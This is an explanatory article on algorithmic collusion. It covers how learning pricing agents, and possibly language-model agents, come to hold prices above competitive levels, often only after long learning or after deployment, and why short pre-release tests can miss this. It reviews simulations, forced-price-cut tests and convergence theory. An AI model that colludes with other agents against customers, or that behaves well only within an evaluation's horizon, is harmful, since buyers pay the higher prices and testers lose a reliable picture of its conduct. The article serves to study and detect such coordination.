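# Detecting harmful coordination between learning agents that appears only after long learning or deployment

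## What it means for coordination to appear late

Many firms let software set their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon as early as 2015. Some pricing software follows fixed rules, and some learns by trying a price, recording the profit and adjusting. When several sellers in one market use learning software, each program's profit depends on what the others charge. In simulations of such markets since 2008, prices have repeatedly ended above the competitive level although nobody programmed the sellers to cooperate. This is usually called algorithmic collusion. Similar questions arise for other agents that adapt to one another, including agents built on language models. Testing such agents before release is hard because their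 behaviour in the first thousand steps may be a poor guide to their behaviour at the millionth.

### Two sellers and their profits

In a simple example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them €1 a unit. In each period, both sellers choose a price of €2 or €3 once and then see the result. Twelve customers buy if the lowest price is €2, and ten buy if it is €3. Customers go to the cheaper seller and split evenly when the prices match.

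| | Rival charges €2 | Rival charges €3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges €2** | €6 each (competitive) | Seller €12, rival €0 (seller undercuts) |
| **Seller charges €3** | Seller €0, rival €12 (rival undercuts) | €10 each (monopoly) |

If the sellers meet only once, €2 is the better price whatever the rival does, because it earns €6 instead of €0 if the rival charges €2, and €12 instead of €10 if the rival charges the higher price. Both charging €2 is therefore the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, the outcome at which no seller gains by changing its price alone. Its prices and profits are the competitive benchmark. A competitive price in this sense can be above cost. Here the sellers keep a margin of €1 because the menu has only two prices, and in markets where products differ, the equilibrium price usually exceeds cost too.

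To measure how far sellers have moved from that benchmark, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the simulation study on which much later work builds, used a ratio that they call the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Two sellers who average €9 a period have a profit gain of (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.75, on a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is the monopoly outcome.

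Some papers report the same kind of ratio for prices, which can differ a good deal from the ratio for profits. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) uses Calvano's market, where the competitive price is 1.4729 and the monopoly price is 1.9250. It reports a mean price of 1.6461, which is 38 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both sellers charged exactly that price, their profit gain under the market's demand formula would be about 0.57. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and levels off near the monopoly price, so a modest price increase can capture most of the extra profit.

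### High prices and collusion

Any price above the benchmark is supracompetitive, whatever sustains it. Collusion here means, more narrowly, that sellers' responses to each other's deviations hold the price up. Calvano and colleagues use the word in the same way, following the economist Joseph Harrington. For example, suppose each seller charges €3 as long as both have done so, and switches to €2 permanently after any cut. A seller that cuts earns €12 instead of €10 once, then €6 in every later period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller gives next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping to €3 is at least as profitable as cutting if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ is at least one third.

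Two sellers can also stay at €3 because neither has tried €2 often enough to learn what it earns. Their profit gain is still 1. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) uses the term "genuine" collusion for prices sustained by reward and punishment, and "spurious" collusion for prices sustained by a failure to find the profitable cut. Price records from quiet periods cannot distinguish the two, so an investigator can force one seller down to €2 for a period and watch what the rival does next.

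*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) defines algorithmic collusion more broadly, as persistent supracompetitive outcomes that nobody designed the algorithms to produce. It cites the argument that high prices harm consumers regardless of the strategy behind them. This is surely right for buyers, but the mechanism matters for forecasting whether high prices will last. Punishment makes a price cut unprofitable even for a seller that knows it could make one. If prices are high only because no seller has discovered that a cut would be profitable, they will stay high only until one does.

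### How a pricing algorithm learns

Most of the simulation evidence concerns Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one cell for each combination of a situation s (for example, "both charged €3 last period") and an action a. The cell holds Q(s, a), an estimate of the discounted profit from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each period the algorithm revises the one cell that it has just used:

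new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α sets how much a single experience counts. Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.9. Both sellers charged €3 last period, and one of them now cuts to €2. Its estimate for that move is 80. It earns €12 but is then in the situation "I undercut my rival", where its best estimate is only 70 because the rival has tended to retaliate. The bracket comes to 12 + 0.9 × 70 = 75, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 75 = 79.5. The estimate for undercutting has fallen slightly, even though the move earned the largest profit in the table. Through many small revisions like this, a punishment strategy can come to deter price cuts without any instruction to collude.

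A Q-learner must also explore by trying actions other than the one it currently rates best. In the simplest scheme, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the top-rated one. Calvano and colleagues let ε decline over time. At the setting they examine most closely, sellers still choose 67 percent of their prices at random after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million, so a test that stopped at 100,000 would have recorded mostly random prices. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, hold ε constant, reasoning that real demand shifts and a deployed algorithm may need to keep exploring to adapt.

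In all these cases, learning changes something that persists, either the cells of a table or the weights of a neural network (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). Language models can also change their behaviour through in-context learning, in which their weights stay fixed and they draw on what they have read so far in a session or on notes in an external memory. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) distinguishes in-context adaptation, which depends on the experience remaining available as text or memory, from weight updates, which do not.

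One agent can learn both in context and through changes to its weights. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models, networks that predict how a history continues, on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. That game has the structure of the profit table above, with €3 as cooperation and €2 as defection. The agents adapted to their opponent in context within each game, and training changed their weights across games. Agents that played half their games against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that knew from the start whom they faced, ended up defecting against each other.

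Weis and colleagues regard cooperation as the goal, which it would be in most settings, but cooperation between two sellers costs customers money. The experiments used small networks in a toy game, so they only suggest that commercial language models could behave the same way. They do show that such agents change on two timescales, over rounds of the game and over training updates. A tester who freezes the weights prevents the changes that come from training, and one who wipes the memory after every short session keeps restarting those that build up over rounds.

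### Why the target moves

In single-agent Q-learning, the estimates are guaranteed to converge to the right values under suitable conditions on exploration, provided the environment is stationary. Agents that learn together make the environment non-stationary for one another, meaning that the payoff of an action changes over time. For example, suppose a price of €3 earns €1 on average when a rival charges €3 in one period out of ten. If the rival comes to charge €3 in nine periods out of ten, the same price earns €9, even though customers and costs haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change through other agents' updates even when its own policy and the objective environment stay fixed. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) describe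 this as a moving learning target.

The market can also change. Demand shifts with seasons and tastes, and costs change, so a price that was a good response in March may be a poor one in June. Firms also update their software, switch vendors, and enter or leave the market, so the agents themselves change. A seller's algorithm registers all of these, like the other agents' learning, as a change in what its prices earn. In a simulation, however, only the other agents' learning happens by itself, so testers have to add the demand shocks and agent replacements.

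Calvano and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee that several Q-learners will converge, or that they will converge to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so one has to run them to find out. Researchers have since proved long-run results for particular learning rules, but there is no general formula for calculating a safe test length from an algorithm's specification.

### Three routes to late onset

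The onset time is the number of periods until harmful coordination first appears and persists. It differs from the convergence time, which is the number of periods until the agents' strategies stop changing by some stated rule. Calvano and colleagues required that no seller's preferred price change in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. Their sellers took hundreds of thousands of periods or more to meet this rule, but began to raise prices much earlier. With constant exploration, strategies may never converge. Play in Meylahn and Schäfer's model keeps moving between competitive and cooperative strategies, and they measure the share of time spent in each.

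Coordination can appear late because it takes a lot of learning. Suppose both sellers in the example have drifted to €2, and each explores in one period out of ten, choosing €3 in half of those cases. Both then charge €3 in the same period with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or once in 400 periods. A seller can learn what follows joint high prices only when such periods occur. At a learning rate of 0.1, the initial guess in a cell still carries 12 percent of the weight after 20 updates, which take around 8,000 periods for this one cell in a table of eight. Calvano's sellers have 15 prices each and 3,375 cells. At the same rate of exploration, any particular pair of prices would come up through both sellers exploring at once only once in 22,500 periods.

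A rare chance event can also decide which price the sellers settle on. Imagine that both sellers start with every estimate at zero, ignore past prices and soon stop exploring. If both happen to try €3 first, its estimate rises to 1 while the estimate for €2 stays at zero, so €3 looks best from then on. If both try €2 first instead, its estimate rises to 0.6 and they stay at €2. Chica and colleagues prove that, with any number of sellers and prices, the path exploration happens to take can lock in either the high price or the competitive one. Their lower bound on the probability covers only one path, in which every seller charges the same high price throughout exploration, so it shows that lock-in can happen but gives little indication of how often.

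When exploration never stops, the lucky or unlucky sequence may come at any time. If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting in a given period, about 90 percent of runs (complete, independent repetitions of a test) lasting 10,000 periods will not contain it. Extra runs give such an event more chances to occur. They help much less in detecting coordination that needs accumulated learning, because every run starts with an empty table and stops at the same point.

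The remaining route is a change after release. Two algorithms that each behaved well against their old competitors may meet for the first time, or one of them may be updated, and they then start from a situation that the test never contained. A 2025 article by Bichler and colleagues describes how margins in German towns with two petrol stations rose by 28 percent when both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, while margins at local monopolies did not change. A trial with one adopter might have found no such increase, however long it ran. Change can also end collusion. The same article reports experiments in which collusion broke down once the researchers moved trained pricing policies from their training environment into a different market.

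### Two errors of a short test

A test's evaluation horizon is the number of periods it runs. If the horizon is shorter than the onset time, the sellers can pass the test because their coordination has not yet formed. Concern about this familiar error has spread beyond pricing. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform on which language-model agents share a simulated world for 15 days, built partly to expose dynamics that short evaluations miss.

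The opposite error is to mistake a transient for a lasting outcome. A transient is behaviour that persists for a long time but disappears if learning continues. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) study Q-learners that do not condition on past prices, in a class of games that includes the table above. They prove that when the sellers keep exploring at a small constant rate, only the competitive outcome survives in the long run as that rate approaches zero. But in their simulations, the time to reach it grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors. A tester who sees steady high prices over a long horizon and reports that the sellers have settled on them would be wrong about the algorithms' long-run behaviour.

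That tester might still be right to stop the release. Harm depends on the price and on how long buyers pay it, as Meylahn and Schäfer stress, so a transient that outlasts the product's time on the market does as much damage as a permanent one. Learning also does not always end in competition. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses agents that form beliefs about their opponents' strategies, test those beliefs against what they observe, and experiment less when they expect higher profits. If the sellers are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, every outcome that survives in the long run has profits above the competitive benchmark, so under that rule the competitive phase may be the transient.

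## Simulated sellers that learn from scratch

In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak simulated firms that used Q-learning to decide how much to produce. The firms held back output, which keeps prices up, and held back even more when they had no memory and cared only about current profit. Firms like that cannot punish a rival, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that these firms had failed to find their best strategy rather than learned to collude. They designed their 2020 study to separate the two explanations. Many later claims about how long collusion takes to form are based on this study, and the figures depend heavily on its settings.

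### The market and the learning schedule

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 a unit to supply. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

share₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. At the competitive price of 1.47, each seller earns 0.223 per period and about 6 percent of customers buy nothing. At the monopoly price of 1.93, each seller earns 0.338 per period and 27 percent of customers buy nothing.

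The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and each remembers only the two prices of the previous period. A seller's table therefore covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, or 3,375 cells. The discount factor is 0.95. At the start, each cell holds the discounted profit that its price would earn against a rival choosing at random.

In period t, a seller picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), so exploration fades sooner when β is larger. Calvano and colleagues made 1,000 runs for each combination of 100 values of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, and 100 values of β, up to 0.00002. A run ended when the strategies had not changed for 100,000 periods or after a billion periods, whichever came first.

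Nearly all runs converged. Convergence took about 400,000 periods when exploration faded quickly and several million when it faded slowly. Later papers quote figures from 400,000 periods to over a million, all within this range. At the midpoint of the grid, with α = 0.125 and β = 0.00001, the average was 850,000. The profit gain was much less sensitive to the settings and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across the grid. For closer study the researchers chose α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, where the profit gain averaged 0.85.

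The table grows to around 50,000 cells with three sellers and over 750,000 with four. The profit gain fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Some of that decline came from leaving the length of exploration unchanged. When the researchers let three sellers explore more and lowered the learning rate to match, the gain rose to about 0.75. A tester who tunes a schedule for two sellers and then uses it for four will probably underestimate how far the four can coordinate.

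Random entry and exit hindered collusion more than any other change tested. When one seller joined and left the market at random, the profit gain fell below 0.60 and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable share of cases, but the outcome was still far from competitive.

### What an early test records

In the setting chosen for closer study, a seller picks a random price with probability e^(−0.000004t). The table shows how this affects what an observer would see at different points in a run. Its last column uses six periods because most punishments in this market end after five to seven.

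| Period | Prices chosen at random | Chance that neither seller chooses at random | Chance of six such periods in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.2% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 67% | 11% | about 1 in 600,000 |
| 500,000 | 14% | 75% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 96% | 80% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.03% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

After 100,000 periods, then, a tester who only looks at prices has almost no chance of seeing a punishment run its course, even if the sellers' tables already contain one. (For β = 0.00001, the paper states that 14 percent of choices are still random at this point. Its own formula gives 37 percent, and 14 percent is the chance that both sellers choose at random in the same period.)

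The tables are also immature at 100,000 periods. Over a whole run, chance alone brings a seller to each cell about 20 times. Each of these visits requires three random choices (both sellers' previous prices and the seller's own current price), so its probability falls as e^(−3βt), and about 70 percent of the visits come in the first 100,000 periods. But the rival is choosing mostly at random during that time, so the estimates are based on behavior that will soon change considerably.

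Early profits can also raise a false alarm. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate that two sellers choosing at random from Calvano's menu of prices charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.280 each, a profit gain of 0.50 before either has learned anything. If the menu is instead spread evenly around the competitive price, random choice earns only 0.172, a profit gain of −0.44. In the first few thousand periods, the profit gain therefore mostly reflects the tester's choice of prices.

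Calvano and colleagues correct for this by comparing the sellers' profits with those of hypothetical sellers that explore equally often and otherwise charge the competitive price. Relative to this benchmark, profits begin to rise very soon, modestly at first and then more strongly. A test that uses this benchmark can therefore give a warning much earlier than one that waits for convergence.

### Forcing a seller to cut its price

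To find out why the price stayed high, Calvano and colleagues let a run converge and then forced one seller, for a single period, to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period, given the rival's current price. Both sellers then went back to following their learned strategies, without exploration. They recorded the prices that followed and compared the deviating seller's discounted profit with what it would have earned if it had not cut its price.

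Suppose both sellers have settled on a price of 1.78, and the researchers force one of them to cut its price. In the next period, the rival drops its own price by about 13 percent, to around 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both sellers then raise their prices back to 1.78. The cut costs the seller that made it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. Across all starting prices, cutting was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

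Small price cuts are more informative. When the researchers lowered a seller's price from 1.78 to only 1.74, the seller itself cut the price further, to about 1.55, in the next period. If the price were simply drifting back to its resting point, it would not first move further away. The further cut is what the seller's table would lead it to do if a rival usually retaliated after such a small cut.

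If prices were high only because the sellers had not discovered that undercutting pays, a forced price cut should be profitable. The researchers also tested conditions that give collusion little or no support. With a discount factor of 0.35, future punishment matters little, and the profit gain fell to 0.16, of which the coarse price menu alone could explain about 0.12. Sellers without memory, which cannot react to a cut, also had only modest gains. This is good evidence that the high prices in the main experiment depend on memory and concern for future profit, as collusion requires.

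The forced-cut test is not conclusive. Den Boer and colleagues construct a pair of strategies that passes it without being an equilibrium. There are two prices, and both sellers normally charge the high one. If seller A undercuts, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, which looks like a short punishment. But A does nothing when B undercuts, so B could take A's customers indefinitely. The pair therefore looks collusive unless the test forces B to cut. The obvious remedy for this case is to force each seller to cut in turn and to report how many individual runs show punishment, since an average over 1,000 runs can hide those that do not.

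Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, describe a further problem, which Epivent and Lambin found in the same environment. The Q-learners punish a rival's price increase in the same way as a price cut. Sellers that had learned to defend a high price would have no reason to punish an increase, so this suggests that their Q-tables prescribe low prices after almost any unfamiliar event. Still, punishing indiscriminately deters price cuts just as effectively as punishing only cuts. The finding therefore weakens the claim that the sellers have learned a collusive strategy more than it weakens the prediction that prices will stay high.

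Abada and Lambin had already questioned the forced cut in 2020. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suggested that insufficient exploration was one cause of what they called "seemingly collusive outcomes". Den Boer and colleagues also describe work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that fits this explanation. In that work, the sellers updated their estimates for every price by working out what the prices they had not charged would have earned, and they ended up at competitive prices.

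Calvano's results support the explanation only partly. Both sellers were playing a best response to each other in only 50.5 percent of the runs, so mistakes were common. But the mistakes cost an average of just 0.2 percent of profit, and the profit gain was almost the same in the runs without them (0.854) as in all runs (0.849). More exploration also tended to go with higher profits, up to a point. If too little exploration were the main cause of high prices, more of it should have lowered them. However, exploration died out in all these runs, so they don't show whether high prices would survive if the sellers kept trying price cuts. Later proofs show that high prices would not survive this under some learning rules.

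### The outcomes behind an average

Only 28 percent of Calvano's closely studied runs ended with both sellers charging the same constant price. In 37 percent, the sellers settled on different constant prices, and in 36 percent, prices cycled. The profit gain of 0.85 is an average over all of these runs.

Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) found high profits in a market where two sellers take turns setting prices. In each period, one seller may change its price while the other's stays fixed. The products are identical and cost nothing to supply, and customers go to the cheaper seller. There are seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. A seller about to move considers only its rival's current price, so its table has 49 cells. The monopoly price is 1/2, at which each seller earns 0.125. Klein used the most competitive equilibrium of the turn-taking game as the competitive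 benchmark, because the one-shot Nash equilibrium does not account for turn-taking. In that benchmark equilibrium, the sellers undercut each other step by step until one returns to a high price, and each earns about 0.061.

In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (2026), Siegieda repeated this experiment 1,000 times with Klein's settings and sorted the runs by the prices in their final 50,000 periods, and then did the same for sellers with unequal memories. The shares below are from the paper, and the average prices are calculated from its group averages.

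| Final behaviour | Both remember one price | One seller has no memory | One seller remembers two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/6 | none | 74.2% | none |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both charge 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Prices cycle | 29.5% | none | 5.0% |
| Average price | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

When both sellers remember one price, the average price is 0.42, which is not one they can choose. The most common result is a steady price of 1/3. Only a quarter of the runs reach the monopoly price. In nearly a third, the sellers keep undercutting each other, but one of them raises its price again well before prices reach the bottom. Customers in these runs see frequent price changes that look like competition, while the sellers earn 0.094 each, about 50% more than the benchmark.

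Giving one seller a longer memory doubles the share of runs at the monopoly price, yet the average price barely moves, from 0.42 to 0.44. A tester who compared only the averages would probably conclude that memory made no difference. Removing one seller's memory has a large effect in the other direction. Most of those runs settle at 1/6, where profits are only slightly above the benchmark. (The paper's text ranks prices in this case above those of the symmetric market, but its own tables show the opposite.)

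The number of runs matters as well as their length. With ten runs of the symmetric market, the chance of never seeing the price of 2/3 is about 70 percent.

Klein's schedule always ends after 500,000 periods. By the halfway point, sellers choose only one price in a thousand at random, and by the end only one in a million. Siegieda reports that chance events early in exploration determine where a run settles, and that its behaviour then stays the same. Such stability is to be expected once exploration has practically stopped, so it is little evidence about sellers that keep experimenting.

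### Periods and calendar time

A million periods last about 12 days if each takes a second, nearly two years if each takes a minute, and 114 years if each takes an hour. The average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of Calvano's grid would take 97 years if prices were set hourly. Periods cannot be arbitrarily short, because a seller cannot learn what a price earns until customers have reacted to it, which for many products takes more than an hour.

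den Boer and colleagues add an objection that does not depend on the clock. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1 percent of the total that it is supposed to maximise. During those 165 periods, Calvano's sellers choose almost every price at random. The collusive profits come hundreds of thousands of periods later, when by the algorithm's own standard they are worth practically nothing. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

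Den Boer and colleagues also explain why the process is so slow, using a version of Calvano's market with only the competitive and the monopoly price. A seller has no reason to reward or punish a rival that is choosing at random, because the rival's next price doesn't depend on what the seller does. They prove that, for any discount factor, if exploration is frequent enough, then in the only equilibrium each seller charges its best price against a random opponent. In the two-price market, charging the high price whenever both sellers charged the same price last time becomes an equilibrium only once exploration falls below 29 percent. Under this strategy, a seller punishes a price cut for one period and then returns to high prices. A harsher strategy, in which a seller never returns to high prices after a cut, becomes possible at 52 percent.

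After that, the sellers still need luck, because both have to try the high price in the same period, usually several times, and one seller's confidence in that price must last until the other's has built up. The chance that both try it at random in a given period is about 2 percent when the forgiving strategy first becomes possible, and falls to less than 0.01 percent some 28,000 periods later.

It might seem that faster-fading exploration would solve the problem. den Boer and colleagues tried this, with 1,000 runs for each value of β.

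| β | Period in which the forgiving strategy becomes possible | Runs ending in a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

When exploration fades a hundred times faster than in the middle row, the sellers hardly ever collude. A tester who speeds up the exploration schedule to save time may therefore remove the collusion that the test is meant to find, and the sellers will then pass.

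High prices were more common in these runs than collusion. At β = 0.0001, fewer than half the runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, but both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. This may also explain why Calvano's sellers earned extra profits so early, because profits can rise before a stable system of rewards and punishments exists. For 15 prices, nobody has worked out when such a system becomes possible, because there are too many strategies to check.

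The limit of 165 periods assumes that the firm really discounts profits by a factor of 0.95 per period. This is implausible with hourly prices, because a euro tomorrow would be worth only 29 cents today. A firm that discounts at ordinary interest rates cares about profits many years ahead. But in the two-price market, as a Q-learner's discount factor approaches 1, the share of collusive runs falls towards zero and convergence takes longer. However much the seller discounts future profits, its customers still pay the high prices when they come.

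den Boer and colleagues doubt, too, that competing firms would all choose this algorithm, with the same settings and the same starting date. In one of their comparisons, with a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each achieved about 49 percent of the possible gain in discounted profit. When one of them switched to Exp3, a standard algorithm that gradually favours prices that have earned well, its share rose to 62 percent and the remaining Q-learner's fell to 26 percent. That is a strong argument against expecting Calvano's exact set-up in a real market. It is weaker as an argument about pricing software in general, because firms may buy similar products from the same vendor or keep a program that is not the best available.

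Calvano and colleagues anticipated much of the timescale objection in 2020. They pointed to the early rise in profits and to financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place within days, though they conceded that their demand model does not fit such markets. They also noted that Q-learning is slow by design, because it updates one cell at a time, and that other algorithms need less experience. Researchers have since found some that converge much sooner. It is also risky to rely on slow learning for protection in real markets, since margins at German petrol stations took only a couple of years to rise.

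They also replied that firms can train algorithms in a simulation before using them, which takes a few seconds of computing time per run. To test how much of this training carries over, they paired sellers that had already learned to collude with new partners and switched exploration off. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so the sellers had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular opponent. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. den Boer and colleagues answer that a firm cannot learn its customers' preferences in isolation, and that even this faster recovery comes long after the first 165 periods. Their point about customers limits both what a firm can gain from training in advance and what a tester can learn from a simulation, because a simulation can cover a century of hourly prices in seconds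 but only for the customers programmed into it.

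## Theory of which outcomes last and how long they take to arrive

A simulation shows the prices sellers had reached when researchers stopped it. For the simplest learning rules, theorists can also work out which prices would last if it ran forever. Their results seem to contradict each other. In some, only competitive prices last, while in others high prices can become permanent or are even the only outcome that lasts. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about memory, exploration and the learning rate.

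### Why the guarantee for one learner fails for two

The guarantee for a single Q-learner in a fixed environment requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation and its learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace. The two-price market from the beginning shows why the estimates then approach the right values. Suppose a seller without memory, with a discount factor of 0.9, faces a rival that always charges €3. The seller earns €12 per period by charging €2 and €10 by charging €3. The right estimate for €2 is 120, the value of earning €12 in every period. For €3 it is 118, which is €10 now plus 0.9 × 120. If all the seller's estimates are within 10 of the right values, the target for the next update is within 9, because the update multiplies the estimated part by 0.9. The errors therefore keep shrinking.

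If the rival always charges €2 instead, the right estimates are 60 and 54. A seller that had learned the first pair of values perfectly would be wrong by 60 or more as soon as the rival switched. A rival that is also learning does switch, partly because of what the seller has been charging. The errors may then grow as fast as learning removes them, and the proof no longer applies. Against a rival with either fixed price, the seller would learn to charge €2, but two such sellers facing each other can stay at €3.

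The guarantee can also fail when the environment does not change. Chica and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Rothschild, in which a lone seller facing unknown but unchanging demand may settle permanently on a price that is not the most profitable. The seller learns about a price only by charging it, so it never corrects a mistaken estimate of a price it has abandoned.

For a single learner with the convergence guarantee, "converged" means that the estimates have stopped changing and are right. With several learners, it can mean that prices, each seller's preferred price in every situation, or the sellers' estimates have stopped changing. If exploration continues, it may mean only that the share of time spent at each price has settled, while prices keep moving. None of these implies a Nash equilibrium, because each seller may be wrong about a price it no longer tries.

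### What lasts when exploration stops

Xu and Zhao study two sellers without memory in markets where the cheaper seller takes all the customers, both sellers earn more at a higher common price, and some price cut is always profitable. Each seller keeps a table with one estimate per price. They limit these estimates to finitely many digits, as a computer does, so there are finitely many possible pairs of tables. The next pair depends only on the present one and on chance, so the process is a Markov chain, a well-studied type of random process.

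The analysis begins with sellers that never explore. Whatever tables they start with, they end in an absorbing state, which is a pair of tables that further learning doesn't change. In that state, both sellers charge the same price, and each values it at exactly the profit from charging it forever. In the two-price market, either both sellers value €3 at 100 and €2 at less than 100, or both value €2 at 60 and €3 at less than 60.

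Unequal prices cannot last because the higher-priced seller earns nothing, so its estimate for that price falls until another price has a higher estimate. The sellers also cannot alternate forever between two shared prices, since they would have to pass through unequal prices. But they can settle on any available price, as long as both charge the same one. Xu and Zhao use this to explain why simulations of memoryless sellers end at such different prices.

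### Why only the competitive price survives steady exploration

Now suppose each seller keeps exploring with a small constant probability ε. No state is permanent any more, but the process spends some long-run share of its time in each. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not approach zero as ε does. Xu and Zhao prove that only the Nash state, in which both sellers charge the competitive price, is stochastically stable.

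In the two-price market, both sellers in the Nash state value €2 at 60 and €3 at 54. If one of them tries €3, it earns nothing and the update target is 0 + 0.9 × 60 = 54, so its estimate for €3 does not change. Both sellers must experiment at the same time to disturb this state, which happens with probability of order ε². A single experiment, with probability of order ε, is enough to leave any other absorbing state. When ε is one in a thousand, simultaneous experiments happen roughly once in a million periods, and single experiments roughly once in a thousand.

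This comparison is not enough to complete the proof, because the sellers could move from one high-price state to another without ever reaching the Nash state. The harder part of the proof shows that the sellers can always get from a high-price state to the Nash state one experiment at a time. The proof cannot rely on them undercutting each other step by step, because Q-learners often abandon a price war halfway.

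The table shows such a price war, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Both sellers start at €3, seller B tries €2 once in period 1, and neither seller explores after that.

| After period | Prices charged (A, B) | A's estimate for €2 | A's estimate for €3 | B's estimate for €2 | B's estimate for €3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €3, €3 | 95.00 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 100.00 |
| 1 | €3, €2 | 95.00 | 99.00 | 100.11 | 100.00 |
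| 6 | €3, €2 | 95.00 | 94.15 | 101.08 | 100.00 |
| 9 | €2, €2 | 93.96 | 94.15 | 99.86 | 100.00 |
| 1,000 | €3, €3 | 93.96 | 100.00 | 99.86 | 100.00 |

B's experiment earns €12 and lifts its estimate for €2 just above 100, so B keeps undercutting. A earns nothing, and after six periods its estimate for €3 has fallen below 95, so A switches to €2 as well. Now each seller earns only €6, and their estimates for €2 fall. Three periods later, both sellers' estimates are again higher for €3 than for €2, and they return to €3 together, which Xu and Zhao call a bilateral rebound.

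Prices look the same after the war as before it, but both sellers' estimates for €2 are now lower. In general, if a seller has preferred a price for a while and then drops it, its estimate for that price must have fallen in the meantime. If only B experiments, repeated wars lower A's estimates. A's estimate for €2 cannot fall below 60, because two sellers at €2 still earn €6 each, but its estimate for €3 can, because an undercut seller earns nothing. Once A's estimate for €3 is below 60, A charges €2 whatever B does, and B does best to charge €2 too.

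The theorem requires that the probability of trying each price shrinks in proportion to ε. It does not cover Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, in which sellers rarely try prices that they rate poorly. A seller charging a high price may therefore hardly ever try the price cut that would end the arrangement. Xu and Zhao cite a proof by Dolgopolov (2024) that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration, and Chica and colleagues add that this requires fast enough learning. So a tester needs to know how a seller explores as well as how often.

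The outcome also depends on how the sellers update their estimates. Xu and Zhao prove that sellers that revise their estimates for all prices in every period, as in Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, reach the Nash state even without exploration. The proof requires a single competitive equilibrium. Decarolis and colleagues (2023) found that the same kind of updating reduced competition in an auction with several equilibria.

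### Why the competitive price takes so long to arrive

The route to the Nash state is easy to follow when only B experiments, but experiments by A can undo progress towards that state. After the price war in the table, A values €2 at 93.96. If A tries €2 while B charges €3, the update's target is 12 + 0.9 × 100 = 102, and the estimate rises to 94.76, so a single experiment restores most of the value lost in the price war.

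Experiments with unprofitably low prices do the same. Suppose the menu also includes €1.50, at which 13 customers buy. Undercutting a rival at €3 with this price earns €6.50, less than the €10 from staying at €3. But the update also adds 0.9 × 100 for the future, so repeated experiments can lift the estimate for €1.50 as high as 96.5. A seller that stayed at €1.50 could never earn more than 65. If a price war later brings the seller's price down to €1.50, the estimate for that price drops every period the seller stays there, and the seller raises its price again.

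Exploration therefore pushes the sellers both towards the Nash state and away from it. Xu and Zhao approximate this with a random walk that goes one step forward, goes one step back or stays in place at each move. The time to arrive depends very strongly on the balance between forward and backward moves.

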